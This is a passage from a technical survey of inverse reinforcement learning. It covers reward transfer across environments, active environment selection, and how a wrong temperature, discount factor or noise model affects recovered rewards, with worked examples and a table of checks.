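where $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments can identify together. The number of environments does not appear. For visiting in turn, the same analysis gives $d_\star|\mathcal P|/(nm)$, where $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of environments. Active selection therefore has the better guarantee if there are more environments than identifiable directions.

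The theoretical warm-up is extremely long, and its length still depends on the number of environments. Meeting the warm-up condition in the paper's experiments would take at least millions of rounds, but the experiments last 100, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

In an environment outside the available set, the regret bound has a second term that does not shrink with more demonstrations. This term is proportional to the largest curvature of $H_P$ in directions that none of the available environments identifies, times the square of the maximum norm allowed for the weights. Removing it requires adding a suitable environment to the set.

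### Results in random environments and mazes

The first experiments use random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learns from 100 trajectories in a set of 10 environments and is scored by its largest regret over 1,000 unseen environments. In a "uniformly diverse" set, all pairs of environments differ by a similar amount. In an "arbitrarily diverse" set, some environments are nearly redundant and others are isolated. The table gives the regret times 100, averaged over 20 runs.

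| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up of 33 rounds | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Visiting the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active selection helps most when some environments are more informative than others. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, it concentrated on the environments whose rewards transfer well to the others and on the most isolated one. The regret bounds do not predict this advantage, because the number of environments, 10, is probably far smaller than the number of identifiable directions of a reward with 100 entries.

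With a single environment, copying the policy worked better than learning a reward. This makes sense because any reward in the class other than the log-policy reward implies a change in behavior under new dynamics, and if the logged demonstrations provide no evidence for that reward, the change can easily be worse than no adaptation.

The second set of experiments uses 100 mazes on a grid of 49 cells, with rewards for waiting in any of three goal cells. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case regret that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. Active selection with a warm-up caught up with the version without one after about 60 trajectories.

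The rule often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the cells and moves within reach are equally good. A reachable goal makes most of the demonstrator's choices nearly certain, and these carry much less information than random choices.

In the random environments, choosing all environments before seeing any demonstrations worked almost as well, but in the mazes it worked worse than visiting environments in turn. All these experiments used small environments with dynamics known to the analyst, and simulated demonstrators that were exactly soft-optimal.

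### Transfer from a single environment

Often only one environment has a demonstrator, and the data from the new environment is a log of transitions collected by agents that were not pursuing the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how, in this setting, estimation errors in a normalized reward affect the policy in the new environment.

The obvious two-stage method estimates the normalized reward from the first log, then treats it as known and solves for soft Q in the new environment. Any error in solving the first stage passes directly into the new reward. The paper's alternative solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels this error to first order.

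For example, suppose the first stage must solve $q=1+0.9q$, whose solution is 10, but stops at 9. The right side is then 9.1, so the equation is off by 0.1. Adding $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$ to the estimate gives 10. The joint equations contain this correction automatically, but they cannot correct a wrong transition probability (for instance, if the 0.9 should have been 0.89), so errors in both sets of estimated dynamics remain.

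For finite sets of candidate functions, the paper proves that the mean-square error of soft Q in the new environment is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n_1}+1/\sqrt{n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of transitions in the two logs. The regret is at most proportional to the square root of this bound, so halving the guaranteed regret takes 16 times as much data. Both methods have this rate, but the joint method also requires the first log to cover the states and actions that the optimal agent visits in the new environment. The main analysis assumes that the demonstrator's policy is known exactly.

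The paper compares the methods on a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 episodes from the first environment and 25,000 from the second. At a temperature of 0.05 in the new environment, solving jointly reduced the mean-square error of soft Q from 5.41 to 3.17, but regret only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant that starts from the two-stage solution and learns a correction also reached a regret of 0.168, although its reward error was more than three times that of the two-stage method.

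All these errors are relative to the normalized reward, and the choice of normalization changes the predictions. In the toy problem, the prediction is that the superintendent will replace 43% of the worn engines of the new type if the reward for keeping an engine is set to zero, and 59% if the reward for replacing one is set to zero. Longer logs of both kinds would make each prediction more precise but would not bring the two closer together, because the second log does not record what the superintendent himself does with the new engines.

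## When the demonstrator or the model is not as assumed

A longer log reduces errors from estimated action frequencies and transition probabilities, but not errors from the analyst's assumptions. In the two-state example where staying has zero reward, an analyst who knows the discount factor estimates the reward of moving in state 0 with a standard error of about 1 after 400 visits to that state, and about 0.1 after 40,000. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the demonstrator's is 0.9 is off by 15 at both sample sizes.

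### A wrong temperature

Assuming the wrong temperature does less harm than getting the other assumptions wrong. If the analyst assumes $\lambda'$ instead of $\lambda$, the recovered log-policy reward, like any reward normalized to zero, is $\lambda'/\lambda$ times the right one. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so an agent trained on this reward at temperature $\lambda'$ behaves exactly like one trained on the right reward at $\lambda$, under any dynamics.

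Assuming the wrong $\lambda$ matters when the analyst combines the recovered reward with an amount in known units. Suppose the superintendent has one state, no future to consider and $\lambda=1$, and replaces the engine 10% of the time. The reward for keeping the engine is 2.2 higher than the reward for replacing it, but an analyst who assumes $\lambda=2$ recovers a difference of 4.4. If the city adds 3 to the reward for replacing, he will replace the engine 69% of the time, but the analyst will predict 33%.

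Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their transfer results still hold for imperfect demonstrators, with an additional error term for the demonstrators' shortfall. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a similar term, proportional to the shortfall, that also covers a wrong temperature. The shortfall is small for small mistakes. For the superintendent, it is 0.002 per decision if the assumed temperature is 10% too high and 0.008 if it is 20% too high.

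Demonstrators with different temperatures are a harder problem, because pooling their logs changes the relative sizes of reward gaps as well as their scale. Suppose two people with the same reward, one at temperature 0.5 and the other at 2, each contribute half the data. In a one-time choice with a gap of 1, they pick the better option 75% of the time on average, which looks like a gap of 1.1 at $\lambda=1$. With a gap of 5, they pick it 96% of the time, which looks like a gap of 3.2. The larger gap is five times the smaller one, but looks less than three times as large in the pooled log. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* expects such differences between experts and institutions, and leaves estimating the temperature from data to future work.

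### A wrong discount factor

If staying is the reference action, with reward zero, the soft value in the two-state example is $-\log\pi(\text{stay}|s)/(1-\gamma)$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. The reward for moving also changes.

| Assumed discount factor | Moving in state 0 | Moving in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 14.92 | −15.73 |
| 0.95 | 29.96 | −30.77 |

Both rows exactly reproduce the demonstrator's probabilities of moving, 0.8 and 0.1, as long as the simulated agent uses the same discount factor as the analyst. An agent that discounts at the true 0.9 but has the rewards in the lower row moves 95% of the time in state 0 and 2% in state 1.

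Most of the 15.04 error is shaping. If soft values differ by at most $D$ between states, an error of $\Delta$ in the discount factor moves the reward by at most $\Delta D/2$ in class distance, measured by the largest absolute value. When $f$ is fixed and only $\gamma$ changes, the reward changes by $\Delta$ times the expected next value of $f$. This change has a range of at most $\Delta D$, and shaping can remove its midpoint, which leaves at most half that range. In the example, $D$ is 30.08 and $\Delta$ is 0.05, so the bound is 0.75, which is also the actual class distance.

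People may not have a single discount factor. Behavioral research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, meaning they are much more impatient about a delay that starts now than about the same delay starting next year. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists this case as future work.

### A different kind of noise

A demonstrator's noise can also differ from the softmax rule. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which the demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\lambda)$, but $Q$ is the ordinary optimal value without an entropy bonus. Such a demonstrator makes random mistakes but places no value on future randomness.

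Suppose option B has a reward 1 higher than option A, with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. A leads to a state with one available action, and B leads to a state with ten. All of these actions have zero reward and end the episode. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks B 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes soft-optimality, and knows that the later rewards are zero, adds $0.9\log 10=2.07$ to the value of B for future entropy. This would make B more attractive than the demonstrator's choices suggest, so the analyst infers that A's reward is 1.07 higher than B's. This estimate has the wrong sign, and more data from this environment would not correct it.

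### How much misspecification a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of problem in general. They treat a behavioral model as a function from rewards to policies. The analyst believes in a model $m$, but the demonstrator follows a model $g$, so with unlimited data the analyst finds a reward $\hat r$ with $m(\hat r)=g(r)$, where $r$ is the true reward. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate call $m$ $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

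- Whenever $m(\hat r)=g(r)$, the two rewards are at distance at most $\varepsilon$.
- Whenever $m(r_1)=m(r_2)$, the two rewards are also at distance at most $\varepsilon$, so the method works when the model is right.
- Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $m$ can produce.
- The two models are not identical.

The 2022 paper requires the two rewards to rank all policies the same way, rather than using a distance. Under that requirement, the soft-optimal model tolerates only a wrong temperature. The tolerated models are exactly those that apply $m$ to a reward transformed in a way that preserves the ranking. For rewards on state-action pairs, only shaping and multiplication by a positive constant preserve it. Shaping doesn't change the policy, and multiplication is equivalent to changing the temperature.

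If the recovered reward only has to have the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The soft-optimal model does not work for all such demonstrators, because a soft-optimal demonstrator may prefer an action with a lower ordinary value if it leads to more options.

The negative results in the 2024 paper use the STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. They concern three small errors:

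| Small error | Result |
|---|---|
| The observed policy is slightly off | No continuous model guarantees a distance below 1 |
| The discount factor is slightly off | No model that ignores shaping guarantees a distance below 0.5 |
| The transition law is slightly off | No model that depends only on expected rewards guarantees a distance below 0.5 |

The results for the discount factor and the transition law hold however small the error is. Skalse and Abate guessed in 2022 that nearly correct values would give nearly correct rankings, but the later theorems show that this is not guaranteed.

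The proof for the discount factor uses two rewards that lead to the same demonstrator behavior. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or detour through another state. The first reward adds 900 to the original reward for entering the detour state and subtracts 1,000 from the original reward for leaving it. The second reverses both signs. At $\gamma=0.9$ the changes cancel, so a demonstrator who discounts at 0.9 behaves identically under both rewards. At $\gamma=0.89$ the detour is worth 10 more under the first reward and 10 less under the second. With large enough amounts, the two rewards rank policies in nearly opposite ways at 0.89, so the distance between them is close to 1. The analyst cannot tell which reward the demonstrator has, and any single reward the analyst reports must be at least half that distance from one of them.

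A similar pair of rewards exists for the transition law. On a grid where each move slips diagonally two times out of three, the first reward gives 1 for any step that goes right, including diagonal ones. The second gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, which also averages 1. Both give the opposite amounts for steps to the left. The two rewards are equivalent on this grid, but if moves never slip, the first favors going right and the second favors going left.

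### Why small errors can still have small effects

These theorems are compatible with the Lipschitz bound on class distance because they measure something else. The result for perturbed policies comes from rescaling, as in the earlier example of two nearly equal policies with opposite rewards.

The other two results come from the unlimited size of shaping terms. The detour example needs soft values that differ by 1,000 between states. For $D=1{,}000$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the bound $\Delta D/2$ is 5. The example reaches this bound because each altered reward moves the comparison by 10, and shaping can split that change between the two alternatives. With a limit on $D$, the class distance therefore shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor. Errors in the transition law behave the same way, which is consistent with the infinite Hausdorff distances already found for unlimited $f$.

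Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid their negative results, provided that the restricted set still contains the true reward. The theorems are also worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them. If the analyst has good reason to consider a preference of 1,000 for one state over another implausible, using a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 is a minor problem. A larger error, such as 0.95 instead of 0.9, can still be serious for anyone who reads the normalized reward literally.

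### What one environment cannot show

With unrestricted rewards, the soft-optimal model cannot be rejected using logged choices from a single environment, because the log-policy reward fits any policy with only positive probabilities. The model fits a superintendent who chooses at random as well as one who wants the buses to break down. At most, the analyst can detect that the choices depend on something left out of the state, such as the date or the previous month's decision.

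Holding out part of the log does not help, since every reward in the class predicts the same choices on the held-out part. Observed choices can contradict the predictions when the analyst restricts the reward, changes the environment or intervenes.

A restricted reward class can fail to fit the demonstrations. Suppose the analyst assumes that the reward in the two-state example depends only on the state. The advantage of moving is then $\gamma$ times the difference between the two soft values, with opposite signs in the two states, so the two probabilities of moving must add up to 1 for every discount factor and temperature. The demonstrator's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. With about 400 decisions per log, a statistical test detects this conflict in about half of all logs. The test rejects the assumptions jointly and does not identify which one is wrong.

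A second environment can test the assumptions even when rewards are unrestricted. The superintendent's old log leaves only one number that affects his behavior undetermined, the soft value of a worn engine relative to a fresh one. His replacement probabilities for the new engines must therefore lie on a curve, which passes through 7% for fresh engines and 61% for worn ones. If he replaced 13% of the fresh ones and 61% of the worn ones, no reward would explain both logs at $\gamma=0.9$.

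The curve depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, so two environments also provide evidence about $\gamma$. If he replaces 61% of the worn engines of the new type, he should replace 7.4% of the fresh ones at $\gamma=0.9$, 7.6% at 0.95 and 4.9% at 0.5. Even if everything else is known exactly, distinguishing 0.9 from 0.5 takes about 430 months with a fresh engine of the new type, and distinguishing 0.9 from 0.95 takes about 65,000.

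Changing the reward by a known amount makes it possible to estimate the temperature. If the city adds 3 to the reward for replacing, a replacement rate near 69% supports $\lambda=1$ and a rate near 33% supports $\lambda=2$. Removing an option tests the softmax rule itself. In a one-time choice among three actions, the rule requires the probabilities of the other two to keep the same ratio when one is removed. If nearly all of the removed action's share goes to one of them and the ratio changes, the rule is wrong.

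### A routine for checking a recovered reward

None of the following checks is difficult, and all but the last use only the original log.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on random halves of the trajectories | The two rewards differ a lot | Too little data |
| Refit by period or by demonstrator | The rewards differ more than those from random halves | Changed preferences, mixed demonstrators or a missing state variable |
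| Vary the discount factor | The conclusion changes | The assumption is driving the conclusion |
| Vary the floor on probabilities | Some rewards move with it | Actions that the log rarely or never contains |
| Compute the eigenvalues of $H$ | Some are close to zero | Reward directions that the log cannot determine |
| Predict behavior under new dynamics | The prediction is no better than copying the old policy | Wrong normalization, discount, transition law or softmax rule |

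As in sample splitting, each trajectory must stay whole. Agreement between random halves says nothing about the assumptions, because both fits share them.

The range of discount factors should include values that other people would defend. For the data on short illnesses, the results across this range would be a reason to report the difference in value between two policies rather than the normalized reward.

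Two floor values a factor of ten apart are enough to show how the floor affects the recovered reward. The log-policy reward changes by $\lambda\log 10$, or 2.3 at $\lambda=1$, for an action whose estimated probability is below both floors, and barely changes for well-observed actions.

Predicting behavior elsewhere is the most valuable check and the only one in the table that tests the chosen member of the class. The right benchmark is the old policy, which predicts that the superintendent will replace 50% of the new engines that are worn, while the reward with $f=-2$ predicts 61%. About 150 months with a worn engine are enough to distinguish these predictions in four logs out of five. If he replaces about 50%, the analyst has no reason to prefer that reward to a copy of his old policy.

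### Demonstrators with known shortfalls

An analyst who doubts the softmax rule can assume only a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, without modeling the noise. The proofs for this approach use rewards without an entropy term, so they do not apply directly to soft-optimal demonstrators.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes one optimal demonstrator and several imperfect ones, with a known limit $\xi$ on each imperfect demonstrator's loss from any starting state. The optimal demonstrator's behavior shows only that the actions he avoids are no better than the ones he takes. If an imperfect demonstrator takes one of the avoided actions, that action can't be much worse. For example, in a one-time choice between two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the rewards could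 be anything from 0 to 1 if we observe only the optimal demonstrator. If an imperfect demonstrator who always takes the other action loses at most 0.2, the gap is at most 0.2.

Extra, imperfect demonstrators narrow the feasible set of rewards only if they behave differently from the optimal one and the bound on their suboptimality is tight. Poiani and colleagues also prove that including them makes the feasible set statistically harder to estimate. Sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves the best possible worst-case rate when the imperfect demonstrators are close enough to optimal.

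*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not assume an optimal demonstrator. For each person, it collects the rewards under which that person's loss is at most a declared level, then keeps the rewards common to all these sets. It requires rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1, since otherwise the declared losses would have no fixed scale.

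In a one-time choice between two actions, let the rewards be $x$ and $1-x$, with a true $x$ of 0.75. If a demonstrator takes the first action 60% of the time and has a declared loss of 0.2, the compatible values of $x$ run from 0.33 to 0.75. If the demonstrator instead takes it 90% of the time and has a declared loss of 0.05, the range narrows to between 0.47 and 0.75. Values below 0.5 in this narrower range still favor the wrong action, but by at most 0.06.

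Adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink it if its declared loss is smaller than the share of time it spends on previously unvisited state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. With a share of 0.3 and 100 visited pairs, the set is certain to shrink if the declared loss is below 0.003.

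Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by how much a truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. One bound on this error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behavior and has a small declared loss. The other requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's declared loss is tight enough to rule it out, but no demonstrator has to be close to optimal. Both theorems assume the demonstrators' visit frequencies are known, so neither gives the number of demonstrations needed.

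They also construct cases in which the first bound is arbitrarily small but an entropy-based estimator, with temperatures set from the declared losses, still has constant error. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes. A method based on ranking the demonstrators has the same problem.

The declared losses play the role of the temperature, but errors in them do more damage. If the analyst declares a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.2 for the demonstrator who takes the better action 60% of the time, the largest allowed $x$ falls to 0.625, which excludes the true reward. More data cannot correct this, because additional demonstrators can only shrink the set of allowed rewards.
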